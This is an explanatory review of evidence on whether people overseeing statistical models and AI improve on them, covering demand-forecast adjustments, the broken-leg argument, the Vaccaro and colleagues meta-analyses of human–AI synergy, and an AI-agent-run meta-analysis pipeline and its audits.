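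Kuncel and colleagues also address the objection that jobs change and leave the formula out of date. They reply that the main dimensions of job performance have been stable for decades, and that a weighted sum still predicts well when its weights are somewhat wrong, unless a cue that used to be a good sign becomes a bad one. They say nobody has observed such a reversal, and that if one occurred, they would ask experts for new weights to use in the formula. This reply is convincing for choosing managers, whose work has changed slowly, but less so for settings where a single event can change the outcome overnight.

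The results may not carry over to medicine either. The systematic review *Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules versus Clinical Judgment* (2015) compared statistical rules for diagnosis with doctors' judgments of the same patients. In the few studies available, the rules were rarely better. Usually one method ruled out the disease in more patients but also missed more cases, so the two methods probably used different thresholds for calling a patient ill.

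### What if the expert sees the formula's answer?

These meta-analyses mainly compared formulas with experts (A − H in the notation used earlier). None of the three averages measures whether an expert who sees the formula's result and may change it does better than the formula alone (C − A), which is the human-in-the-loop question.

Kuncel and colleagues required studies to compare a formula with an expert using the same data, but the expert didn't have to have seen the formula's prediction. They cite a 1987 survey in which 2% of people who assessed job candidates used purely mechanical methods, while close to half combined statistics with judgment. They say it is unknown how well these mixed methods work. They suggest letting experts make limited adjustments to a mechanical score, or requiring them to record why they departed from it, but present both as ideas for research. The review of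 diagnostic rules did accept studies that compared a doctor using a rule with the doctor alone or the rule alone, but its conclusion about which is superior compares rules with judgment.

An expert who predicts less accurately than a formula may still be able to improve its predictions. Suppose the formula's predictions correlate 0.44 with job performance and the expert's correlate 0.28. An equation that uses both can reach 0.47 if the two sets of predictions correlate 0.3 with each other. If they correlate 0.5, it reaches about 0.45, which is hardly better than the formula alone. These gains apply when an equation sets the weight given to the expert's opinion. When the expert has the final say, she sets that weight herself, and her inconsistency can again affect the final answer.

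### How well do people adjust forecasts?

Much better evidence on C − A, the gain over the machine alone, comes from companies that forecast demand for their products. Software produces a statistical forecast, and planners can change it before the company acts on it. Researchers can then measure the gain without a separate experiment by comparing both forecasts with actual demand.

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared the accuracy of more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies before and after planners adjusted them. The adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the companies. Larger changes tended to bring larger improvements, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Lowering a forecast was much more likely to improve it than raising it. Upward changes were also more often in the wrong direction, which suggests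 that planners were too optimistic about sales.

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues' *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), an earlier version of the study, describes how the planners worked. At the start of each period, people from departments such as marketing, sales and production met to review the software's forecasts alongside promotional plans, weather forecasts and stock levels. Three manufacturers, which made medicines, food and household products, changed between 61% and 92% of their monthly forecasts, with a median increase of 20% and a median decrease of 14%. A retailer changed only 8% of its weekly forecasts in one product group and 14% in another.

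A change in the right direction can still make a forecast less accurate. Suppose the software predicts sales of 100 units and the planners raise this to 160. Their forecast is more accurate only if sales exceed 130, the midpoint between the two. If the company sells 125, the planners were right to expect more than 100, but they have increased the error from 25 units to 35. A large change therefore improves a forecast only when the software's error is also large. The large changes did well, which suggests that planners often had a good reason for them, such as a promotion that the software didn't know about. This doesn't mean that planners should make their small changes bigger.

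People may often make small changes to forecasts without a good reason. In experiments reviewed in a 2006 paper by Fildes and colleagues, people adjusted forecasts even when they had no extra information, partly because they saw patterns in random variation. Their adjustments tended to improve the forecast when they had reliable information about a specific event that the statistical model had left out. OTexts' *4.7 Judgmental adjustments*, a chapter in a forecasting textbook, similarly recommends adjustments when there is significant additional information, and warns against using them to correct a pattern that the model seems to have missed.

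A later analysis, *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), is less favourable to the planners. It applied a common method to about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of the products, though results differed between datasets. Lowering a forecast again worked better than raising it. The share of products that improved doesn't show how large the gains and losses were, so the planners may have helped more or less than it suggests. But they probably weren't just guessing, because random changes that average out to zero increase a forecast's expected error and so would have made most products' forecasts worse.

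These studies have some advantages over the older research on experts and formulas. The planners were doing their real jobs, and they found out within weeks how much the company had sold. They also had information that the software lacked, since many of the systems extrapolated only from past sales. Planners would have less to add to a system that already included promotions. The results may also be biased if a study uses sales to measure demand. If planners lower a forecast and the company then stocks too little, it can't sell more than it has, so the low forecast could look accurate when it had partly caused the low sales.

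### The broken leg

Meehl gave the best-known argument for letting people override a formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but you know that he has just broken his leg. The formula has no variable for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the data, so it would be sensible to ignore its prediction. Some human supervision therefore seems necessary however accurate the formula is.

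However, people may mistake ordinary cases for broken-leg exceptions. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions, including five for real exceptions that it gets wrong. An expert corrects all five, but she also overrides the formula on 20 ordinary cases that she believes are exceptions. The formula was right on 16 of those 20, so she fixes four more errors but adds 16 new ones. She ends up with seven fewer correct answers than the formula.

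Lens-model research suggests that experts depart from consistent weighting too often in ordinary assessment, since these departures add little or no accuracy. But it can't rule out that a few departures are valuable. A correlation across a hundred applicants hardly changes when an assessor makes an unusually good judgment about one of them, even though that applicant may matter more than all the others.

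Demand forecasting is a better test because events missing from the formula's data are common. A promotion or the loss of a large customer can invalidate a sales forecast, just as the broken leg invalidates the prediction about the professor's evening. The success of the larger adjustments suggests that planners can recognise such events, while the failure of many small ones suggests that they also intervene when nothing unusual has happened. Recording the reason for each departure from the formula, as Kuncel and colleagues propose, would help to tell these cases apart. A company could then check whether adjustments explained by "promotion next week" improve its forecasts more often than those explained by "the number looks low".

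## Do people working with AI outperform the AI alone?

Demand planners often improve on their software's forecasts, but they do one kind of job and have information that the software lacks. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covers a much wider range of tasks, including classifying images, predicting house prices and writing code. On average, people working with AI outperformed the AI alone (Hedges' g = 0.30), but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.03 to 0.62, so the true average difference could be zero.

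This comparison with the AI alone is the broadest direct test so far of whether adding a person to an automated system helps, but it is easy to miss because it appears in the supplement. The abstract reports only synergy, and the main text adds the gain over the human alone.

### What the 2024 analysis found

Vaccaro and colleagues preregistered the study, meaning they recorded their plan before carrying it out. They searched the databases in July 2023, then followed citations to and from the papers they had accepted. When a paper showed its results only in graphs, they asked its authors for the numbers, and if nobody replied, they used software to read the values off the graph.

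Because every experiment had all three arms, they could compare people working with AI against four baselines, using the same 370 results each time. The supplement gives these averages:

| People with AI, compared with | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone (gain over the human alone) | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The AI alone (gain over the AI alone) | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
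| Whichever did better alone (synergy) | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Whichever did worse alone | 1.14 | 0.90 to 1.38 |

The gain over the human alone is fairly large. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 means a randomly chosen person working with AI would outscore a randomly chosen person working alone about 67% of the time.

The gain over the AI alone is much less certain. Its interval includes both a negligible loss and a gain almost as large as the one over people alone. The experiments' results vary too much to tell whether the average gain is above zero, so they don't show that people add nothing to an AI's performance.

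By a simple count, adding a person to the AI raised accuracy about as often as it lowered it. Vaccaro and colleagues plotted the 315 effects from decision tasks scored by accuracy. The combination was more accurate than the AI alone in 165 of them (52%) and less accurate in 150. It was more accurate than both the AI and the human in 140 (44%).

The requirement for three arms also excludes tasks that a person or an AI can't do alone, because there would be no solo performance to compare with the combined result. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Collaboration may be most valuable in those tasks.

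### How can the gain be positive when synergy is negative?

The average gain over the AI alone can be 0.30 while the average synergy is −0.23 because the two measures have different baselines when the human is better than the AI. The AI alone outperformed the human alone in 249 of the 370 effects, and there the two measures should be equal. In the other 121, synergy compares the combination with the human, while the gain over the AI still uses the weaker AI as its baseline.

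| Who did better alone | Effects | Gain over the human alone | Gain over the AI alone | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 249 | 0.74 | −0.53 | −0.54 |
| The human | 121 | 0.40 | 2.20 | 0.46 |

The figures come from models that estimate both groups together, so some that should be identical differ slightly. When Vaccaro and colleagues analysed the groups separately, synergy and the gain over the human alone were both 0.39 in the second group.

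An average that counts every effect equally comes close to the published results:

- gain over the AI alone: (249 × −0.53 + 121 × 2.20) / 370 = 0.36
- synergy: (249 × −0.54 + 121 × 0.46) / 370 = −0.21

Both calculations include nearly the same loss from the first group. The first calculation is positive because the second group contributes 2.20 instead of 0.46.

The figure of 2.20 is very large for an effect of this kind, but it is a poor guide to how much a reviewer would add to a good system. Seeing the AI's answers improved these people's performance by only 0.40 over working alone. The remaining 1.80 or so, more than four-fifths of the gain, is the lead they already had over the AI (H − A).

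In the first group, the same arithmetic puts the AI's lead over the human at about 1.27 (0.74 + 0.53), and people who worked with the AI closed about 58% of that gap. They improved a lot, but would have improved more by copying the AI's answers. These sums are approximate because each g is a difference divided by the spread of scores in its own study.

If an organisation had to apply one rule to all of these tasks, having people work with the AI would beat having them work alone by 0.64 on average. It would do about as well as full automation, or somewhat better, but worse by 0.23 than choosing the better of the human and the AI for each task. To make that choice, the organisation would need to know in advance which was better, and Vaccaro and colleagues knew this only from the results. An organisation can find out by testing its staff and its AI on a sample of its own cases, and a synergy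 of −0.23 suggests that such a test is worth the effort.

An agency considering full automation usually has an AI that does at least as well as its staff, so the cases where the AI alone outperformed people are more relevant to it than the overall average. In those cases, adding a person lowered performance by about half a standard deviation (95% confidence interval −0.74 to −0.32). Vaccaro and colleagues had not preregistered the comparison by who did better alone, which is a reason for some caution. But chance is unlikely to explain the difference between a loss where the AI was better and a large gain where people were better.

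### Are combinations worse than either alone?

The 2024 result is that a person and an AI together do worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, but not worse than both. Some people think it means worse than both. The paper's wording invites this misreading, because "worse than either" can mean worse than one or worse than both. Vaccaro and colleagues write in the discussion section that the combinations "performed worse than either the human alone or the AI alone", and in *AutoAnalysis* that they "underperformed either humans or AI working alone".

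On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, and better than whichever of the two, people or AI, was worse alone by 1.14. In the experiments where the AI was stronger, the combination on average performed between the two alone, as it did for the fake hotel reviews in Cabrera and colleagues' study.

Some press coverage repeated the ambiguity or made it worse. MIT Sloan's press release, *Humans and AI* (2024), stated that human–AI teams "didn't surpass" AI alone. The estimated gain was positive, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The release also suggested that humans alone or AI alone would have been more effective, which is true only for someone who picks the better of the two each time. Another MIT Sloan article correctly reports that, on average, human–AI combinations do not outperform the best human-only or AI-only system.

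TechTarget's *Humans and AI* reports that having humans or AI work independently led to better outcomes "in most cases". For accuracy on decision tasks, the better of the two beat the combination in 56% of comparisons, so the claim is narrowly true if it refers to the better one. But a reader could easily conclude that removing the human or removing the AI would work equally well. *Max-Planck-Institut*, a German article on wissen.de, claims that the combination did worse than the better partner in all cases, but it did better in 44% of the comparisons of decision accuracy.

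### How the model averages the effects

An ordinary random-effects model would treat every effect as a separate study. It would therefore give far too much weight to an experiment that tested ten versions of a system on the same task, perhaps with the same control group.

The three-level model avoids this by splitting each observed effect into four parts:

yᵢⱼ = μ + uⱼ + wᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

- yᵢⱼ is the observed effect of version i in experiment j.
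- μ is the average true effect across all experiments.
- uⱼ is how far the experiment's own average lies from μ.
- wᵢⱼ is how far this version's true effect lies from the experiment's average.
- eᵢⱼ is sampling error, the part due to which people happened to take part.

The analysts calculate the variance of e for each effect from the number of participants and the spread of their scores. Software then estimates the variances of u and w from the scatter of the results. If results are similar across versions of the same experiment but differ between experiments, the variance of u will be large and the variance of w small. For synergy, Vaccaro and colleagues' results imply a variance of about 0.90 between experiments and 0.29 within them.

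These variances determine how much each experiment counts. If an experiment has k effects, each with sampling variance v, its weight is:

Wⱼ = 1 / (0.90 + (0.29 + v) / k)

Suppose v is 0.05, roughly the value for an experiment with 40 people in each arm. An experiment with one effect then gets a weight of 0.81, and one with ten effects gets 1.07, only about a third more. Extra effects make the estimate of an experiment's own average more precise, but they give no information about other experiments.

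The difference can be large. In an invented example, one experiment has a single effect of +0.5, and another has ten effects that average −0.5. The overall average is −0.41 if all eleven effects count equally and −0.07 with the weights above.

The next step is to work out how uncertain the average is. If an experiment compares several versions of an AI with one control group, and the people in that group happen to be unusually good, all the versions will look worse than they are. Their sampling errors are therefore related. Vaccaro and colleagues handle this with robust variance estimation, which takes the uncertainty from how far whole experiments land from the average. In simplified form, with ȳⱼ for the average effect in experiment j:

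SE² = Σ Wⱼ²(ȳⱼ − μ)² / (Σ Wⱼ)²

Here SE is the standard error of the average, and the sums run over experiments. Each experiment contributes one term to the top sum, however many effects it has, so versions that share a control group, and therefore its chance errors, aren't treated as independent evidence.

Finally, the analysts use the standard error to calculate a confidence interval. They use a t distribution, a bell curve with thicker tails, with degrees of freedom based roughly on the number of experiments. Synergy has about 92 degrees of freedom, compared with the 369 that 370 independent effects would have given. Its standard error is 0.08, so the interval is −0.23 ± 1.99 × 0.08, or −0.39 to −0.07. The true size of the gain over the AI alone varies much more between experiments, so its standard error is twice as large, at about 0.165. As a result, the synergy of −0.23 is statistically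 significant, but the gain of 0.30 is not.

### Do the results hold up in other analyses?

The model treats experiments as independent even when they come from the same paper. Vaccaro and colleagues think this is reasonable because the experiments had different participants and different tasks or treatments, but they also tried grouping the effects by paper. In further checks, they removed unusual results and effects they had estimated from graphs or other information in a paper. They also repeated the analysis, leaving out one effect, experiment or paper at a time.

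| Analysis | Synergy | Gain over the human alone |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| Effects grouped by paper | −0.22 (−0.41 to −0.04) | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) |
| Without unusual results | −0.25 (−0.39 to −0.11) | 0.60 (0.50 to 0.69) |
| Without estimated effects | −0.21 (−0.36 to −0.05) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.75) |
| Leaving one out, range of averages | −0.28 to −0.19 | 0.61 to 0.66 |

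For the third row, the researchers looked for effects more than three standard deviations from the model's prediction and effects with an unusually strong influence on the average. They removed 11 effects from the synergy analysis and nine from the other. The results barely changed in any of these checks, so neither average depends on one unusual study or a few misread graphs.

They did not report the same checks for the gain over the AI alone. The checks matter more for that average, because it combines a group at −0.53 with a group at 2.20, and a few extreme results among the 121 could change it considerably.

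Synergy also has a small downward bias that none of these checks would remove. Its baseline is whichever scored higher, people alone or the AI alone, and the higher score is more likely to have been raised by chance. Suppose that people alone, the AI alone and the combination are all equally good, and that 50 participants contribute to each score. The higher of the two solo scores will then exceed the true level by about 0.08 standard deviations on average, so synergy will average about −0.08 even though combining them did no harm. The bias nearly disappears when one side is clearly better. Since the average leads were 1.27 and 1.80, the bias probably explains only a small part of the −0.23. The overall gain over the AI alone doesn't have this problem, because its baseline is always the AI.

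In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same 370 effects with a Bayesian method that averages over several statistical models. They separated the experiments by whether participants found out the right answers as they went along. Synergy was −0.17 in the 272 effects without such feedback (95% credible interval −0.37 to 0.00) and 0.12 in the 98 effects with it (95% credible interval −0.28 to 0.34). If the model is right, each interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value.

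Neither figure is clearly different from zero. For the experiments without feedback, the Bayes factor is 1.4, meaning the data were only 1.4 times as likely if average synergy differs from zero as if it is exactly zero. This is very weak evidence of a difference. Splitting the data leaves less information in each group, so these results aren't directly comparable with the original analysis. Still, they make the negative average look less secure than its p-value of 0.005 suggests. No reanalysis has found a clear overall gain.

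### The 2026 analysis of generative AI

The 2024 analysis mostly covered experiments with older AI, such as image classifiers and risk scores. In *AutoAnalysis*, a preprint dated October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues ask the same questions about generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. They include 1,955 effects from 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis.

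Unlike the old analysis, the new one included papers that reported how people performed with and without AI even if they did not report how the AI performed alone. Only 171 effects, from 54 of the 451 experiments, can therefore be used to assess synergy. The new analysis has five times as many effects as the old one, but fewer than half as many from experiments that also tested the AI alone.

| | 2024 analysis | *AutoAnalysis* |
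|---|---|---|
| Gain over the human alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74), 370 effects | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), 1,955 effects |
| Synergy | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07), 370 effects | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), 171 effects |

Again, people do better with AI than without it, but not as well as the better of the person or the AI alone. Estimated synergy is somewhat worse in the newer studies (−0.35 versus −0.23), but the difference is only about as large as its standard error, so it isn't evidence that collaboration has deteriorated.

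Vaccaro and colleagues also looked for unusual results by checking whether each experiment differed significantly from what a model fitted to the others would predict. They found eight such experiments among the 54 in the synergy analysis, when chance alone would produce about three. Without those eight, the synergy estimate moves from −0.35 to −0.20 but remains clearly negative (p = 0.004). The gain over the human alone falls less, from 0.53 to 0.45, when they drop 49 of the 451 experiments. An experiment with an extreme result may be sound, so the smaller figures aren't necessarily more accurate. But a few experiments greatly affect the size of the loss without changing its direction.

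The preprint lists the comparison with the AI alone as a secondary outcome but gives no figure, so the broadest evidence on generative AI doesn't yet include a published average for human supervision against full automation. Synergy gives a rough lower limit. The better of the human and the AI is always at least as good as the AI, so the combination's gain over the AI alone should average about −0.35 or higher in those 171 effects. That average could be well above zero if the human was often the better performer, as happened in the 2024 analysis.

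Comparing the two *AutoAnalysis* averages directly is also unsafe because, unlike the averages in the 2024 analysis, they don't come from the same experiments. The gain over the human alone is based on all 451 experiments, and synergy on 54. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that experiments with an AI-alone arm may differ systematically from the rest. For example, researchers may be more likely to test the AI alone when they expect it to do the whole task well. If so, these experiments would overstate how much a typical organisation loses by keeping people involved.

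### A meta-analysis run by AI agents

Vaccaro and colleagues collected the 2024 data by hand. *AutoAnalysis* uses a pipeline of AI agents that reruns on a schedule, so its results can change as new papers appear. The counts below are for the data released with the preprint.

| Stage | What happens | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| First collection | The researchers search two databases and add the studies from 12 earlier reviews | 1,759 records |
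| Citation search | An agent finds papers that cite, or appear in, the reference lists of accepted papers | 15,495 records |
| Screening | An agent reads each title and abstract | 2,403 papers |
| Full-text review | An agent finds a readable copy and applies all the criteria | 420 papers |
| Extraction | An agent records averages, spreads, group sizes and features of each study | 1,955 effects |

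Papers that the pipeline accepts in one cycle become starting points for the next citation search. The screening agent runs on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, and the agent that reviews papers and extracts data runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The pipeline is itself close to fully automated, because its output normally stands without a person deciding on each paper.

Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 30 papers themselves at each of three stages (screening, full-text review and extraction), but they call this a sanity check and report no figures for it. The audit agent, which runs on a model from a different company (Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1), agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions. It found no incorrect average, standard deviation or sample size at the extraction stage.

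Samples of 30 give imprecise estimates. If the observed agreement is 90%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 97%, and if it is 83%, from about 66% to 93%. The 83% figure may understate how often the agents agree about what a paper contains, since the disagreements arose when the audit agent couldn't get the full text. Finding no extraction errors is encouraging, but if one paper in 20 contained an error, a sample of 30 would still include none about 21% of the time.

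The audits are also unlikely to find eligible papers that the pipeline missed. The screening agent rejected 13,092 records. If 1% of those were eligible, the pipeline would have lost about 131 papers, nearly a third as many as it included. A random sample of 30 records would contain about 25 rejected ones, and 78% of such samples would include none of the missing papers. The audit could therefore easily show high agreement even if the pipeline had lost a substantial part of the evidence.

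To measure that loss, researchers need papers whose eligibility they already know, so that they can calculate sensitivity, the share of eligible papers that the AI keeps. The preprint *Improving Evidence Synthesis with Artificial Intelligence* reports a sensitivity of 97.2% and a specificity of 96.84% for AI screening, and an accuracy of 96.96% for extraction. Those results suggest that AI can do this kind of work well, but they don't show how well *AutoAnalysis* does it, because *AutoAnalysis* uses its own agents and criteria.

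A larger audit by the researchers would help, but human checkers may show automation bias, which means following a machine's output when it is wrong. Macnamara (2026) notes that this bias can affect how often people cross-check information. Vaccaro and colleagues guarded against it during extraction by recording the effects themselves before comparing their records with the agent's. Independent checkers who did the same for several hundred papers would provide much stronger evidence than the present samples.

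If the pipeline misses eligible papers at random, the average becomes less precise but stays about right. However, the full-text agent gets papers directly from one computing publisher and otherwise searches for open-access copies, so it may miss more papers from fields where free copies are rare. During extraction, the agent must record whether a higher score is better or worse, and a mistake there turns a gain into a loss of the same size. Each such mistake affects the synergy estimate more than the estimate of the gain over the human alone, because the synergy estimate is based on 171 effects and the other on 1,955.

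## When does the human help, and when does the human harm?

Whether reviewers improve on an AI depends on how many of its errors they fix and how many of its correct outputs they spoil. The earlier example counted overrides because each question had only two possible answers. When there are more than two, a reviewer can replace one wrong answer with another, so only overrides that produce the right answer should count as fixes.

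### How selective must a reviewer be?

If h is the share of the AI's errors that the person corrects, and m the share of its correct outputs that she spoils, the earlier formula becomes, for an AI with accuracy a:

gain over the AI alone = (1 − a)h − am

As before, she helps only if h/m is greater than a/(1 − a), which is about 2.7 when the AI is 73% accurate and 9 when it is 90% accurate.

The fake-review and bird results from Cabrera and colleagues' study fit this formula. The published averages determine only the net change, not h and m separately, so the values of h and m below are illustrative, chosen to reproduce the scores.

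| | Fake hotel reviews | Bird images |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors corrected (h) | 25% | 76% |
| Correct outputs spoiled (m) | 15% | 5% |
| h/m | 1.7 | 15 |
| Errors fixed, out of 8 | 2.0 | 6.1 |
| Correct outputs lost, out of 22 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Resulting accuracy | 69% | 90% |

Other pairs of values would fit too. On the reviews, people who corrected half of the AI's errors and spoiled 24% of its correct outputs would also have scored 69%. Fewer pairs fit the bird results. To gain five answers, people must have fixed at least five of the AI's eight errors, and they can't have spoiled more than three of its 22 correct outputs.

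Solving for a shows that a reviewer stops being useful once the AI's accuracy reaches h/(h + m). With the values in the table, that threshold is about 63% for the reviews and 94% for the birds. Reviewers in the bird task would raise accuracy by about 3 percentage points if the AI were 90% accurate, but lower it by 1 point if the AI were 95% accurate and by 4 points if it were 99% accurate.

These figures assume that h and m stay the same when the AI improves, which is unlikely. A better AI tends to leave only the harder errors, which lowers h, but people may override it less often, which lowers m. An organisation that upgrades its AI would therefore have to measure both shares again.

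### Why does it matter who is better alone?

Suppose a person ignores the AI and always gives her own answer, and that her errors are unrelated to the AI's. If her accuracy is H, she corrects a share H of the AI's errors and spoils a share 1 − H of its correct outputs. Her h/m is then H/(1 − H), which exceeds a/(1 − a) only if she is more accurate than the AI. Working alone, people who scored 81% on the birds would have had a ratio of 4.3, enough to improve on the AI, while those who scored 55% on the reviews would have had only 1.2.

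A person who is less accurate than the AI can still help if she knows which of her opinions to trust. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and a person is right 60% of the time. She is certain about one case in five, and right in 95% of those. If she overrides the AI only when she is certain, she fixes errors in 3.8% of all cases and creates them in 0.8%, which raises accuracy from 80% to 83%.

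In the 2024 meta-analysis, people seldom achieved this. Synergy averaged −0.54 (95% confidence interval −0.71 to −0.37) where the AI was better alone and 0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) where the human was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task overall are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. They point out that the combination can't simply average the two, because an average never beats the better one.

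Their explanation is plausible, but they present it as a hypothesis, and their examples, the reviews and birds, differ in more than people's skill. Someone who doubts the AI's answer about a woodpecker can look at its head again, but nobody can tell from a review's text whether the reviewer stayed at the hotel. So people may do well on some tasks because the evidence lets them check an answer. Sorting experiments by scores that partly reflect luck also affects the averages, as discussed later.

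The notes about the AI's weak spots also meant that participants could improve by reversing its answers where it was usually wrong, but they didn't do this on the reviews. The notes gave the AI's accuracy on two types of review as 40% and 20%. There were only two possible answers, so where the AI was right 20% of the time, the opposite answer was right 80% of the time. Anyone who followed the AI on the 20 ordinary reviews and reversed it on the other 10 would have got 26 of 30 right (87%) without reading any of them.

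Participants scored 69%. The notes raised accuracy mainly because people followed the AI more on the ordinary reviews. On the types of review that the notes covered, Cabrera and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups. They suspect that participants didn't know what to do once they had learned that the AI was probably wrong. The notes about birds described which species the AI confused, so people knew what to look for.

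### Do some kinds of task suit supervision better?

Vaccaro and colleagues also compared decision tasks, in which people choose among options or give a number, with creation tasks, in which they produce something open-ended. Synergy averaged −0.27 for decisions (−0.44 to −0.10) and 0.19 for creation (−0.09 to 0.48). The difference is statistically significant, but the creation average comes from only 34 effects and could be zero.

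They suggest that creation tasks mix two kinds of work. A good illustration needs an idea, which a person may supply, and a lot of routine detail, which an AI can fill in. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two decisions.

A simpler explanation may be that people happened to be better than the AI at the creation tasks. Subtracting the gain over the human alone from the gain over the AI alone gives a rough estimate of the human's lead over the AI (H − A). The table gives this estimate for the four kinds of answer, which together cover all 370 effects.

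| Kind of answer | Effects | Human's lead over the AI | Gain over the AI alone | Synergy (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A number | 24 | −1.68 | −0.77 | −0.81 (−1.20 to −0.43) |
| One of two options | 132 | −0.73 | −0.17 | −0.53 (−0.76 to −0.31) |
| One of several categories | 180 | +0.17 | +0.87 | 0.11 (−0.17 to 0.39) |
| Open-ended creation | 34 | +0.55 | +1.07 | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) |

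Synergy was higher when the human outperformed the AI by more. This pattern also appeared across types of AI. Synergy averaged −0.59 with simple statistical models, which outperformed people by about 0.90, and −0.02 with deep learning models, which performed about as well as people. Part of the pattern follows from the definitions, because departing from a much better partner lowers performance more than departing from an equal one. Still, much of the apparent effect of the task could come from whether the human or the AI was better at it.

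Average synergy also rose with year of publication, from −0.56 in 2020 to −0.47 in 2021, 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in the first half of 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues describe this as a possible sign of progress. The average of −0.35 they later found for generative AI does not suggest that the trend continued, although it comes from different tasks and systems.

*AutoAnalysis* fits the simpler explanation of the difference between creation and decision tasks. In it, Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI alone clearly outperformed people on decision tasks, while the two performed more alike on creation tasks. They don't list task type among the features associated with synergy. If people in 2020–2023 gained from working with AI on creation tasks because the AI was a poor writer, that gain should shrink as AI improves.

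Several features that designers care about made little difference in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Synergy averaged −0.23 for both experts and non-experts. It was −0.25 when the AI explained its output and −0.21 when it didn't. It was −0.12 when the AI gave a confidence score and −0.29 when it didn't. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may want to give these features less attention. But they base this advice on comparisons between different experiments, so benefits in some settings and harms in others could cancel out in the averages.

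### What if people and AI do different parts of the work?

A person can't spoil a correct output that she never sees. Some systems therefore assign each part of the work in advance, to whichever partner should do it better. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis did this, and they contributed four effects:

- Lee and colleagues had physical therapists review an analysis of each patient and give feedback on its features to the AI, which then made the final assessment. It was 93% accurate, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI without their feedback.
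- Hemmer and colleagues trained an AI both to classify images and to predict how well a person would classify them. It kept the images on which it was more confident in itself and sent the rest to a person. Together they were right on 84%, compared with 67% for people and 75% for the AI.
- Lai and colleagues had people edit summaries that an AI had drafted. As mentioned earlier, the edited versions scored lower than those people wrote alone.

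Hemmer and colleagues' result shows how much accuracy can improve when each case goes to whichever is more likely to get it right, the AI or a person. To illustrate with invented figures that match the result, suppose the AI keeps 70% of the images and gets 85% of those right. On the other 30%, people are right 80% of the time, while the AI would have been right 52% of the time. The combined accuracy is 0.7 × 85 + 0.3 × 80, or about 84%, compared with 75% for the AI alone. People are right on only 61% of the images the AI keeps, so asking them to review everything could easily have lowered the score. The disadvantage is that the system is fully automated for most cases, so nobody checks for the AI's errors in the images it keeps.

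Average synergy was 0.22 with a division of labour and −0.24 without one, but the difference isn't statistically significant. The first figure is based on four effects, and its confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87. These experiments are better evidence that dividing the labour can work than of how often it does.

*AutoAnalysis* found a similar pattern in newer experiments, where a division of labour was associated with higher synergy (p = 0.031) and a larger gain over the human alone (p = 0.005). The results of the two analyses agree only on synergy. In the 2024 analysis, the average gain over the human alone was smaller with a division of labour (0.16) than without it (0.64), though four effects are too few to establish that either.

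Vaccaro and colleagues call the moderator tests in *AutoAnalysis* exploratory. They tested each feature separately and did not correct for the number of tests. If ten features made no difference and the tests were independent, at least one test would still give a p-value below 0.05 about 40% of the time. A common correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. With only two tests, the threshold would be 0.025, and the synergy result (p = 0.031) would not meet it. Because features also overlap between studies, Vaccaro and colleagues treat the differences as descriptive and call for controlled experiments.

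### Do explanations help?

Many designers expected explanations to make people better reviewers. If an AI shows which words or parts of an image led to its answer, a person might notice when its reasons are bad. In the formula above, a good explanation would raise h and lower m.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to pool the evidence. It covered 44 studies from nine papers, according to the review *Explain To Decide* (2023). Schemmer and colleagues found that AI with explanations had a positive effect overall, but that people performed no differently with explanations than with AI predictions alone. People who see both may do better than unaided people simply because they have the prediction. There were also tentative signs that people did better with AI on text.

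*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports an experiment on real data that compared people with no AI, people with AI predictions, and people with both predictions and explanations. The predictions generally made people more accurate, but the evidence that explanations helped further was inconclusive. The researchers warn that without the predictions-only group, they could reasonably but wrongly have concluded that explainable AI improves decisions.

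*AutoAnalysis* gives a more favourable result for generative AI, where explanations were associated with a larger gain over the human alone (C − H, p = 0.002). The association would remain significant after correction for up to 25 tests. But it doesn't cover the gain over the AI alone, and Vaccaro and colleagues don't report a similar association with synergy.

Explanations could produce this pattern without making people more selective. If a fluent explanation makes people accept more of the AI's outputs, right or wrong, h and m both fall and people come closer to copying the AI. This raises C − H when the AI is much better than they are.

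### Do people need to find out when they were wrong?

An explanation is more useful to someone who knows how much to trust it. Suppose an AI names the bird in a photograph and marks the part of the image that led to its answer. A participant might discover that the AI is usually wrong when it marks the background, but only if she is told the right answer after each photograph.

In the August 2026 version of their reanalysis, Berger and colleagues report that most researchers gave participants little chance to learn like this. The typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 cases. Only 10 of the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis gave outcome feedback by showing participants the right answers during the main task. None of them compared people who got feedback with people who didn't.

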